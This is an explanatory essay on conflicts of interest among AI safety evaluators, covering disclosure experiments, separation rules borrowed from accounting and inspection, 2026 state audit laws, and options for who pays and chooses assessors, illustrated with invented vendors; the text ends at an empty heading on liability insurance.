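Disclosure rules assume that people who learn of a conflict will adjust for it. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this assumption with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

One volunteer, the estimator, looked briefly at a jar of money from a distance and guessed how much it held, earning more for a more accurate guess. Another volunteer, the adviser, could examine the jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and sent the estimator a suggested figure.

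The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator's guess was accurate and the rest more when the guess was high, which gave the second group a conflict of interest. Only some estimators learned about this conflict. The figures are averages, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Adviser's pay | Adviser's suggestion | Estimator's guess | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards accuracy | $16 | $14 | $2 |
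| Rewards high guesses, not disclosed | $20 | $17 | $3 |
| Rewards high guesses, disclosed | $24 | $18 | $6 |

Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested higher figures, and even higher ones when the conflict was disclosed to estimators. Disclosure raised the average suggestion by about $4, but estimators subtracted only about $3 more than they did without disclosure. Estimators who knew of the conflict also earned less than those who did not.

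Cain and colleagues propose two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply, and they may feel freer to exaggerate because listeners have had fair warning. Once the estimators had heard "$24", they found it hard to ignore, even when they knew the adviser had a reason to inflate it.

In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found similar effects when people estimated house prices. But *Nothing to Declare*, by Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014), found that disclosure improved advice when advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. More of them turned the conflict down when they knew they would have to disclose it.

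The two sets of results are compatible because disclosure can make advice worse when the adviser is stuck with the conflict and better when the adviser can avoid it. An AI vendor can't quickly replace a developer that provides a third of its income. But it can reassign a tester who has a pending job offer, and may do so sooner if the report has to mention the offer.

The coin experiments also probably make the problem look worse than it is in AI assessment, because the advisers were playing a short game with strangers and had no reputation to protect. A vendor that exaggerated a model's safety because it had disclosed its fees would still look bad if another team broke the model a month later. But the estimators could at least glance at the jar, while a bank reading a system card often has no estimate of its own.

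Readers sometimes discount research too much when they learn who funded it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) asked 269 American doctors to read summaries of invented drug trials that varied in quality and funding. Doctors were about half as willing to prescribe a drug when industry was the funder as when the US National Institutes of Health was. They marked down rigorous industry trials as well as weak ones. A vendor that ran an excellent test and disclosed its fees might also lose credibility it deserved.

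Some readers do not adjust for disclosed conflicts of interest. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial with about 1,500 papers submitted to the medical journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Some expert reviewers saw the authors' conflict disclosures and others did not. The average quality rating was 2.74 out of 5 with the disclosures and 2.70 without. The reviewers may have thought the conflicts were unimportant, or may not have known what to do with the information.

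Readers of a statement such as "the vendor has received fees from the developer" learn that the result might be wrong but get no help in working out by how much. More specific information can help, particularly if it lets readers separate the results that a conflict could have affected from those it probably could not.

### A one-page disclosure

*Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on a survey of 28 earlier works, proposes a template for disclosing the background to an AI evaluation. The template covers who the auditors were, what they examined, their methods, their access to resources, the integrity of the process, and how the work was reviewed. Developers could add this information to a system card instead of issuing a separate document.

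The disclosure below applies the same idea to commercial ties. Larch, an invented vendor with revenue of $10 million a year, tested 500 prompt injections against the safeguards of a new model from Alder, an invented developer. Larch reports that 24 of them (4.8%) got past the safeguards.

| Line | Larch's disclosure | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Income | Alder paid us $3.8 million last year. Other developers paid $2.7 million, and businesses paid $3.5 million. Alder's main contract ends in March. | Losing Alder would cost Larch more than a third of its income, and Alder will soon decide whether to renew. |
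| Sales to the developer | Alder paid $0.4 million for this test. It also buys our attack records, hardening and testing software. | Larch has $3.4 million of other business with Alder at stake, far more than the fee for the test. |
| Hardening | We retrained this model in June. The team that did so wrote 300 of the 500 test attacks, and 6 of those worked. Other staff wrote 200, and 18 worked. | Larch is partly testing its own repair. The model resists the hardening team's attacks better than other people's. |
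| Sales to businesses | We sell a monitor that blocks prompt injections. | Larch could also gain from making the model look dangerous. |
| Equity | Alder owns 3% of Larch. One tester has about $200,000 of Alder shares from an earlier job. | Alder's stake gives it little control. The tester has a personal interest in Alder's success. |
| Board roles | Our chief scientist sits on Alder's safety board and leaves the room when it discusses our work. | The board loses a member with relevant expertise when it considers this report. |
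| Jobs | Two of our nine testers worked for Alder in the past four years. A third began job talks with Alder during the test. We took her off the project that day, and a colleague regraded her 140 transcripts, changing 3 grades. | The job talks probably had little effect on the grades. |
| Redaction | Alder could request redactions but could not block publication. It requested five, and we accepted four. One removed evidence about file-sharing tools. | Readers should put less weight on the finding about file-sharing tools. |

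The line on hardening is the most useful because the overall success rate of 4.8% depends heavily on how many attacks Larch chose from the hardening team. That team's attacks worked 2% of the time, and the others worked 9% of the time. If the hardening team had written 400 of the 500 attacks and both success rates had stayed the same, the overall rate would have been 3.4%. The 9% rate is more relevant to a bank that expects attacks from strangers.

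Even so, the gap doesn't prove that the model merely learned the hardening team's habits, because the other staff might be better attackers. Larch could check by running all 500 attacks on a copy of the model from before June. If both groups' attacks worked about equally often on that copy, the later gap would probably come from the hardening.

The income figures show that Larch has strong reasons to keep Alder happy, but they are harder to use because a reader can't turn 38% of revenue into a correction to the 4.8%. They are more useful for deciding how much independent checking to ask for. A bank might accept the result from a vendor that earns 2% of its income from the developer, but want a second test when the share is 38%. Disclosing the renewal date also lets readers see the pressure from future business, but doesn't reduce it.

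Income shares can mislead if the vendor gives only one total for all developers. "Developers provide 65% of our revenue" would be true of Larch, but it would also be true of a vendor with 13 developer clients that each provided 5%, which would lose only 5% of its revenue if one of them left. If naming each large client might breach a confidentiality agreement, the vendor could give the size of each share and name only the developer under test.

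A sum too small to matter to a company can still matter to an employee. If a harsh report lowered Alder's value by 5%, the tester with $200,000 of shares would lose $10,000. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave AI companies usually cannot sell their shares for some time, so this problem will be common among skilled testers. Larch could assign this tester to another developer's model until they sell the shares, or have someone else grade the work.

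Regrading the transcripts gives readers better evidence than a promise that the job talks made no difference. A colleague changed 3 of 140 grades, or about 2%. Larch should report the direction of the changes as well as the number, because readers would want to know if all three made the results less favourable to Alder. Regrading cannot reveal an attack that the tester thought of and decided not to try.

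Larch wrote the whole page, and outsiders can't easily confirm the revenue figures or find out about a job interview that a tester kept quiet. An accountant could check the figures without publishing the underlying contracts. Testers could sign personal statements covering a fixed period before the assessment and promise to report any job discussions that begin before publication.

Readers also have to see the disclosure. If Larch puts it at the end of its own report and Alder quotes only the 4.8%, few people will learn about the June hardening. Larch could permit Alder to quote the result only if Alder prints both success rates, which would add one sentence to Alder's system card.

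## Rules that stop an assessor from selling other services

Separation rules keep an assessor from selling other services to the companies it assesses. They list services that it may not sell to a client, limit how much it may earn from one client, or impose a cooling-off period between working for a company and assessing it. If a vendor only discloses that it hardened the model it is testing, a bank that reads the disclosure still has to decide how far to discount the result. Separation removes that problem by forbidding the vendor from doing both jobs. Accountants, certifiers and inspectors have worked under such rules for years, and lawmakers have begun to adapt them for AI.

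### Bans, caps and waiting periods in other fields

The best-known ban is section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi describe as a response to the Enron and Andersen scandals. The Act (U.S. Congress, *Public Law 107–204*, 2002) bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company while also keeping its books, designing its financial information systems, valuing its assets or running its internal audit, among other services. The firm may still sell services that are not on the list, such as tax advice, if the audit committee of the client's board approves them in advance. The committee can approve a service later if nobody recognised it as non-audit work at the time and all such services come to no more than 5% of what the client pays the auditor that year. This 5% limit does not apply to services approved in advance.

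The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has written detailed rules for the ban. Under the SEC's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, an auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. Many of the bans on specific services are meant to keep auditors from reviewing their own firm's work. For example, a firm may design a client's financial software only if it is reasonable to expect that its auditors won't have to examine the results. The ban on management functions has no such exception, and it covers any "ongoing monitoring function" for the client.

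The SEC's rule also covers ownership and board seats. An auditor loses its independence if either it or the client has any direct investment in the other, or if one of the auditor's partners or professional employees sits on the client's board. If the same rule applied to AI safety assessors, Zico Kolter's seat on the OpenAI Foundation's board would probably stop Gray Swan from auditing OpenAI, even if he recused himself from every decision about Gray Swan.

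A firm can also be disqualified when its staff go to work for a client. The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* describes a one-year cooling-off period for members of an audit team who take a job overseeing the client's financial reporting. If someone moves sooner, the whole firm loses its independence, which gives it a reason to discourage early moves. The Act also requires the lead audit partner to hand over to a colleague after five years.

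The European Union limits fees as well as services. Regulation 537/2014 covers the auditors of "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. After an auditor has sold permitted non-audit services to such a client for three years in a row, it may earn no more from them than 70% of the client's average audit fee. An auditor that gets more than 15% of its total fees from one such client for three years in a row must discuss the threat to its independence with the client's audit committee. If the share stays above 15%, the committee can keep the auditor for at most two more years.

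Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act are closer to AI assessment, because they examine how technology companies manage risks to the public. Article 37 requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. An auditor must not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. Without the second condition, a platform could reward a lenient auditor with a consulting contract the month after the report. Article 37 also bans fees that depend on the audit's result and limits an auditor to ten consecutive years with one platform.

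The international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 (2015 edition) bars bodies that certify management systems from offering consulting on management systems to anyone. A management system is the set of procedures a company uses to control something such as product quality. ISO/IEC 42006 adapts the standard for certifiers of AI management systems. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments draw on ISO/IEC 42006 when deciding which AI assessors to approve.

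ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, sorts them into types. Under the 2012 edition, a Type A body must have no part in designing, making, supplying or maintaining the items it inspects. A Type C body may do such work and inspect the same items for outside customers, as long as different people do the two jobs. A customer who knows the body's type can tell which of these rules applied to the inspection.

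| Rule | Prohibited service | Time limit | Fee threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley section 201 and SEC Rule 2-01 | Bookkeeping, systems design, valuation, internal audit, management and other listed services to the client | During the audit and the period it covers | No cap. Late approval of unlisted services up to 5% of the client's payments |
| EU Regulation 537/2014 | A similar list, including payroll and some tax services | From the start of the audited year until the report, and one year earlier for designing controls | Permitted services up to 70% of the average audit fee. One client up to 15% of total fees |
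| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Other services related to the audited matters | 12 months before and 12 months after | None |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Consulting on management systems | Always for the certifier. Usually two years after consulting by a related company or by a member of the audit team | None |
| ISO/IEC 17020, Type A | Designing, making, supplying or maintaining the inspected items | No fixed period | None |

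### AI-specific duties in law by December 2026

As of December 2026, Illinois and California have enacted independence duties for AI auditors, but Illinois's do not take effect until 2028 and California's until 2029.

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the law in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). California and New York also regulate frontier developers, but *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) finds no equivalent audit requirement in either state's law.

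The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire a third-party auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's safety requirements, including the duty to follow its own published safety framework. The auditor does not have to test the developer's models, so NPR's observation that no law requires outside evaluation of frontier models still holds.

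The Act forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a "financial interest" in the other, and from making any payment depend on the audit's result. It does not define "financial interest", which surely covers shares but may not cover a hardening contract. The SEC's rule treats investments, loans and similar holdings as financial interests, and covers business relationships and non-audit services in separate paragraphs. If Illinois courts read the phrase the same way, the Act would disqualify a vendor that owned 0.1% of a developer but not one that earned 90% of its income from that developer.

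The auditor must also list the conflicts of interest of everyone who worked on the audit. A tester's recent job at the developer would therefore appear in the report, but the Act has no specific rule against using that tester. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

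California's law on AI auditors, as given in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered" audit from January 1, 2029 without registering with the state. Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work, including any system or control they "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client. They must also turn down an audit if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not by itself count as such a relationship.

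Under the law, an auditor's report must describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each weakness the auditor found. The auditor may therefore tell a developer how to strengthen a safeguard, but it can't later audit a safeguard that it strengthened itself.

California also restricts job moves between auditors and their clients. An auditor may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the client while working on its audit. The METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic would have broken this rule if METR's assessment had been a covered audit. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law doesn't include that ban, so auditors could start job talks with the client once the audit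 ends.

The law covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so ordinary red teaming for a system card would usually fall outside it. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead of the law's independence rules. The state may remove an auditor from the register for a violation, but it must first give the auditor a chance to correct or contest it.

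A companion law creates a voluntary status for assessors, called independent verification organisation (IVO), and does not require developers to hire an IVO. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria. An IVO may charge market rates to the company it assesses, but not a contingent fee. The agency must consider whether the IVO has any "operational or management dependence" on that company. That phrase omits financial dependence, but the agency must also consider whether the IVO keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgement.

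Under an early version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. A favourable audit is therefore less valuable to developers, so they have less reason to look for a lenient auditor.

Other American measures are further from binding frontier developers. Kalkar and colleagues report that Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five IVOs and that Virginia has commissioned a study. The federal FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require assessments by licensed IVOs every six months, but it had not become law by early December. A separate federal draft would give IVOs immunity from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct, which would remove one of the main deterrents to careless or lenient reports.

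In Europe, developers of general-purpose models can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Code has no fee cap or cooling-off period like those for financial auditors. It also lets a developer skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if an early search for qualified evaluators fails.

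### Two proposals for stricter separation

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of commercial and political influence. They propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms, so that a developer can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also require a cooling-off period before an engineer who left a developer could audit it, and before an auditor could join a developer. California's final law requires only the first cooling-off period.

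Brundage and colleagues also define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can support. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The first level matches the best current practice. The second, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access to confidential information and a wider view of the company's risks. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

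These levels do not replace separation, because a vendor with enough access for a second-level audit could still be checking safeguards that it built. The level does affect the risk from a conflict of interest, because an auditor at a low level has to decide which of the developer's statements to accept without proof, and a conflict can affect each of those decisions.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a ban, modelled on Sarbanes-Oxley, on IVOs selling remediation or advice to the companies they evaluate. An IVO could not, for example, harden a developer's model and then assess that developer. They would also exclude anyone from an assessment if that person or their immediate family directly owns shares in the company being assessed. A separate body would approve IVOs and regularly review their controls on conflicts. It would conduct no evaluations itself, so it would not compete with the IVOs.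 Kalkar and colleagues work at organisations that promote or provide AI evaluation, and such organisations could gain business if governments adopted a system of approved evaluators.

Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to evaluate businesses that use AI as well as developers. Under their ban, a vendor that advised a bank on securing its AI agent could not then evaluate that agent, but it could still evaluate the developer of the underlying model.

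### The rules applied to one vendor

Rowan, a fictional vendor, has annual revenue of $10 million. Birch, a fictional frontier developer, has paid $4 million of that in each of the past three years for hardening and private red teaming. Rowan finished hardening Birch's latest model nine months ago and continues to red-team it. Rowan also sells monitoring software to banks that use the model. Neither company owns shares in the other.

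Birch now offers Rowan $500,000 a year to audit whether Birch follows its own safety framework. The audit would cover the safeguards that Rowan hardened. The table is written as though the accounting, platform and ISO rules applied to AI developers and the American state laws were already in force.

| Rule | Hardening | 40% of income | Monitoring sold to banks | Could Rowan audit Birch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
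| Sarbanes-Oxley and SEC rules | Banned if it falls in the audited period | No fixed limit | Allowed | No |
| EU Regulation 537/2014 | Banned in the audited year and the year before | Far above the 15% limit | Allowed | No |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Banned for 12 months before the audit | No fixed limit | Allowed | Not until a year after it stops hardening and red teaming for Birch |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Banned if it included advice on Birch's safety procedures | No fixed limit | Allowed | No, if it gave such advice |
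| ISO/IEC 17020 | Banned for Type A | No fixed limit | No specific rule | Only as Type C, with separate staff |
| Illinois Act | Banned only if a contract is a "financial interest" | The same | No specific rule | Unclear |
| California AB 1405 | Banned, with no time limit | Might impair independence | Might impair independence | Not the safeguards it hardened |
| California SB 813 | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | Depends on criteria due by 2028 |
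| EU Code of Practice | No specific rule | Might count as dependence | No specific rule | Unclear |
| Kalkar and colleagues' proposal | Banned | No fixed limit | Allowed, unless Rowan also evaluates the banks | No |

The hardening is Rowan's biggest problem, because most of the established rules would disqualify Rowan for auditing its own work. The 40% share exceeds a numerical limit only in the EU accounting rules. Those rules also cap other services at 70% of the audit fee, which is $350,000 on a $500,000 audit, and Rowan sells Birch $4 million of them.

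None of the rules specifically forbids an assessor from selling monitoring to the users of a model it assesses. The accounting rules mostly address what an auditor sells to its client. The SEC's *Final Rule*, adopted in 2000, states that its limits on services apply only to companies the firm audits. An accounting firm that exaggerated a company's problems would rarely have a product to sell to that company's customers, but Rowan has one to sell to the customers of a developer it assesses.

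A ban on hardening alone could therefore leave Rowan with a bias towards alarm. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a harsh report has a 30% chance of ending Birch's business with Rowan, and that exaggerating has an expected cost of $1 million because Rowan might be caught. With $4.5 million of business at stake, including the audit, Rowan would expect to lose $1.35 million in business. Exaggerating a sound model's faults would then pay only if it brought in more than $2.35 million of monitoring sales. If a ban left Rowan with only the $500,000 audit, the expected loss of business would fall to $150,000, and exaggeration would pay if it brought in more than $1.15 million of monitoring sales.

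Regulators could close this gap with a general test, such as California's ban on business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. They could also specifically ban a vendor from auditing a developer while selling protection to users of that developer's model. That would severely restrict a company such as Gray Swan, whose monitor can be useful to any business that runs an AI agent. A milder rule could forbid a vendor from using its audit findings to sell its own monitor.

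The rules also differ on when an assessor's past work for a developer stops counting as a conflict. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act sets a 12-month period, which is easy to check but fits AI poorly. Birch might replace its model twice in a year and keep none of Rowan's work, or it might keep the same safeguards for three years. California's test, which has no time limit, is whether the audit covers the auditor's own work. This fits the problem better, but someone would have to establish whether the new model contains any of Rowan's old training data, filters or methods. A regulator could combine the two by requiring a 12-month wait and then proof that none of the vendor's work is still in use.

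### Whether strict bans would leave enough assessors

Critics of strict separation can point to a shortage of qualified evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool as small, with a heavy overlap between evaluators and the staff of frontier companies. Brundage and colleagues list rapid growth in the number of auditors among the field's most urgent needs. If only two vendors can run a difficult test and both have hardened the model, a ban on assessing it would leave the developer with a less skilled team that might miss the faults.

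The shortage also means that a strict definition of independence could disqualify every capable evaluator. Under exceptions such as the one in the EU Code, a developer could then truthfully report that its search had failed and go without an outside evaluation. A careful test by a vendor with a disclosed conflict would probably be more useful than no test.

A ban disqualifies more assessors if it covers the whole industry than if it covers only the assessor's own clients. Suppose there are seven developers and six capable vendors, and each vendor sells hardening to three of the developers. Under a rule like Sarbanes-Oxley, which covers only the auditor's own clients, each vendor could still audit the other four, so each developer would have between three and four eligible auditors on average. If the ban covered vendors with significant business at any frontier company, as the AI Evaluator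 Forum's September letter does for embedded evaluators, none of the six would qualify.

Even the narrower ban would exclude a vendor that sells to every developer. If Gray Swan sold hardening to all seven of its reported developer customers, it could audit none of them. But a vendor that knows the rule is coming could harden models for four developers and keep the other three as possible audit clients. The Illinois duties start in 2028 and the California duties in 2029, which gives vendors time to choose.

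An audit also requires several kinds of skill, but no single firm needs them all. A firm with no other business at Birch could read its records, interview its staff and sign the report, while hiring specialists for particular tests. Brundage et al. and Kalkar et al. both support such consortia, and Kalkar et al. would hold one lead organisation accountable for the result. California requires the people on an audit to have the necessary skills "collectively".

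A consortium would help less if the lead firm hired Rowan to test Rowan's own safeguards. Rowan could instead hand over its library of attacks, and the lead firm could add attacks from other sources, run them all and grade the results. Birch's auditors would then have Rowan's expertise without letting Rowan decide whether its own repair had worked.

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the US audit regulator can exempt a firm from the ban on listed services case by case, if the exemption is in the public interest and consistent with protecting investors. Under the Act, state regulators should also not presume that its standards suit small and medium-sized accounting firms outside the federal system. An AI regulator could grant similar exemptions where few vendors have the needed expertise, publish its reasons, and let the exemptions expire once two or three vendors without conflicts of interest could do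 the work.

The mixed evidence from accounting, reviewed by Quick and colleagues, is another reason not to ban every side service. Hardening is a special case because even an honest vendor may test its own work with attacks too similar to those it trained the model to resist. Barring vendors from auditing models they hardened would therefore improve the test as well as remove a financial motive. This is less of a problem with private red teaming for the same developer, so disclosure or a cap on fees may be enough.

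### Separate teams and separate companies

A vendor might offer to keep both businesses but divide its staff between them. At Rowan, one team would harden models and another would audit them, with different managers and no shared drafts. ISO/IEC 17020 allows a similar arrangement for Type C bodies.

Separating the audit team from the hardening team can reduce self-review, and the auditors could develop attacks that the hardening team had never seen. Griffin and Tang found that a rating agency's monitoring team was more accurate than its issuing team, which gives some support to this idea. But investors had already bought on the basis of the issuing team's ratings. A separate audit team at Rowan would help a bank only if the team could publish its findings without the approval of the managers who sell hardening.

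Dividing the staff into separate teams, or putting those teams in two companies under one parent, does not remove the financial conflict, because the same owners still receive all the income. In the Rowan example, a harsh audit costs the owners an expected $1.35 million, whichever subsidiary loses the contract. If Rowan sold the audit business to unrelated owners, the new owners would risk only the $500,000 audit contract, with an expected loss of $150,000.

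Kalkar and colleagues warn against assuming that "organizational separation or professional credentials are sufficient protection". They cite forensic science, where well-intentioned experts still needed safeguards against bias. Auditors at Rowan would know that their colleagues' jobs depended partly on Birch, even if their own pay did not.

The established rules mostly cover more than the company that signs the report. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies its consulting ban to every part of the certifier's legal entity and to companies it controls, and treats consulting by other related companies as a significant threat. Sarbanes-Oxley can apply to people associated with an accounting firm as well as the firm. The new state laws are less clear. The Illinois Act defines "affiliate" but does not use the word in its rule on auditors' financial interests. California defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership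 or corporation, so Rowan could argue that its audit company was not reviewing its own work because a sister company had done the hardening. California could still reject that argument under its general ban on relationships that impair independence, and the state agency can adopt further independence standards before or after registration begins.

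## Changing who pays and who chooses the assessor

Even if Rowan, the invented vendor, sold its audit business to unrelated owners, Birch could still decide whether to hire that business again. Banning side services would not remove this pressure either, because an assessor that sells only assessments still wants to be rehired. Several proposals would therefore have someone other than the developer pay the assessor, choose it, or both.

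Anthropic has accepted part of this argument. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly to evaluate its models because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Each company is expected to invest $1 billion or more over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). A month later, Anthropic also said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

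The table compares five alternatives, with philanthropy and government bodies on separate rows because they create different conflicts.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who selects | Who gets the full report | Conflict it removes | Conflict it creates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Developers together | The fund | The developer and an oversight body | Fear of losing the developer's testing contract | Wish to please the fund and the companies behind it |
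| Regulator or lottery | The developer or a fund | The regulator or chance | The regulator and the developer | Competition for the developer's favour | With a regulator, a wish to find what officials expect |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer and the licensing authority | Ties that would cost a verifier its licence | Competition on leniency, with an official licence |
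| Compulsory insurance | The developer, through premiums | The insurer | The insurer | Profit from leniency, since the insurer pays for harm | Indifference to harm above the policy limit |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The assessor, if the developer agrees | The developer, with a version for the public | Dependence on developers' fees | Dependence on donors, who may own AI shares |
| Government body | Taxpayers | The government | The government and the developer | Dependence on fees and donations | Political pressure |

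### A fund pooled by developers

Koivula and Tlaie want each leading developer to put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In 2025 they estimated that this would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company, roughly what a large American company pays for its financial audit. The Frontier Model Forum would recruit the first members and provide the initial funding. An independent nonprofit would then run the fund and rotate assessors after a set period with one company. The nonprofit would also choose and pay the assessors, so a developer could not respond to a harsh report by hiring someone else.

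The 0.05% rate may be too low for 2026. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. A 0.05% levy on that spending would raise about $26 million a year, far less than the $200 million or more that Anthropic expects to invest each year in its work with Accenture. A levy on capital spending could also miss a developer that rents its computing power and records the cost as an operating expense.

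Companies that join a fund voluntarily can leave it, and are most likely to do so after a report that hurts them. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on what users may post, has this weakness despite strong legal protection. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board, and separate trustees must agree before a board member's contract ends. But as Kalkar and colleagues point out, the board still needs Meta to top up the trust.

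Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund for AI assessments. American drug companies already pay fees that fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials, and they cannot take a drug to a more lenient reviewer. AI developers would pay into the fund in advance on a sliding scale, and neither they nor the assessors would help govern the body that runs it. That body would pay assessors for completed stages of work without needing to see the findings. Assessors would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures, so the fee would give them no reason to be lenient or to exaggerate. Some of the money would go into a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developer nor the original assessor could block.

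A compulsory fund would require legislation, and none of the eight American laws and bills in Kalkar and colleagues' October 2026 survey appears to create such a fund.

### Assignment by a regulator or by lot

A developer can pay for an assessment without choosing who carries it out. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a review of a bank or other financial firm by an outside expert, called a skilled person. The FCA appoints the reviewer or lets the firm do so, and the firm pays either way. A reviewer appointed by the FCA has to impress the FCA to get more of this work.

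In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compare auditing in nine industries and draw the same contrast: an auditor chosen by the company has a reason to be lenient, while one chosen by a public body has a reason to do good work. They call this picture idealised and add that many publicly appointed auditors have conflicts of interest because they also sell consulting.

An assessor appointed by a regulator has a reason to please the regulator. If officials have already criticised a developer, an assessor who wants more appointments might look harder for faults than for signs that the developer has fixed them. A lottery also removes this temptation, because the assessor's findings don't affect its chance of getting the next job. Gujarat's reformed pollution audits assigned auditors at random, but the reform included other changes too.

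But a lottery could pick a vendor that lacks the right skills or has ties to the developer. If three of the six vendors able to test a model had helped to harden it, half of all draws would assign a vendor to check its own work. Kalkar and colleagues would approve each assessor only for certain kinds of work, and would check skills and conflicts before making an assignment. In this example, that check would leave only the three vendors that had not hardened the model. Where several assessors qualified, the work could rotate among them. A developer could object to an assignment by documenting a conflict or a missing qualification, but could not pick the replacement.

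Speed is a harder problem. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a model could be out of date before a three-month public tender chose its assessor. A regulator could approve a panel of assessors in advance and appoint one within days, although each assessor would have to keep staff free for work that might not come.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to having a regulator choose the assessor. Article 92 lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. The Commission can use this power when it needs to investigate a developer, but it doesn't choose the assessor for every new model. The Commission's AI Office was due to gain binding enforcement powers over frontier developers on August 2, 2026, according to Founders Pledge (2026). American legislators have mostly left the choice of assessor to developers.

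### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed "regulatory markets", in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that, under such proposals, the government sets safety outcomes and private organisations compete to check developers against them. Supporters argue that agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies building them and that fixed rules soon go out of date, whereas private verifiers are closer to the technology and could update their tests faster.

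The proposals differ in how much power they give the verifier. In the version Hadfield developed with Jack Clark of Anthropic, a private regulator could penalize developers, according to Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. The nonprofit Fathom's version leaves out those penalties, so a verifier could punish a developer only by refusing certification and losing the customer. *Liability for misuse of models* describes a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball that would protect developers who opt in from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection would make a certificate much more valuable, giving developers more reason to look for a lenient verifier.

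Legislators have turned to licensed or approved verifiers more than to any other arrangement. California's SB 813, Connecticut's pilot, the federal FRONTIER AI Act and an Ohio bill all rely on them. In Connecticut, certification can help a company defend itself in a civil case. The Ohio bill would let the state revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or whose methods became obsolete. Illinois has no licensing system, but developers there also hire their own auditors.

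CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the two California bills, and that Fathom helped draft the federal one. The laws let developers choose who assesses them, although the developers' support does not make the laws weak.

Scholl objects that credit rating agencies also had government recognition before the 2008 financial crisis. If an employee at one agency doubted that a package of loans deserved the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. An agency that refused lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. A verifier could face the same choice if the harm from a lenient certificate took years to appear.

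Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that government oversight would keep verifiers from "rubber-stamping" developers' work to retain their business. Whether he is right depends on how often the government checks assessments and how reliably it detects leniency. In the earlier invented example, a harsh report cost a vendor an expected $1.8 million in lost business, and exposure for leniency cost it $10 million. If the $10 million is now the value of the vendor's licence, honesty is more profitable only when the chance of exposure is above 18%. A licensing authority that repeated one in five assessments and caught every lenient one among them would raise that chance to 20%. If it caught only half of them, the chance would be 10% and leniency would be more profitable.

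Kalkar and colleagues propose that an oversight body review a mix of assessments, including some chosen at random, those with the most serious consequences, and those that drew credible complaints. To check whether a verifier had left out its best attacks, the body would need the same scarce skills as the original assessment required.

### Compulsory liability insurance

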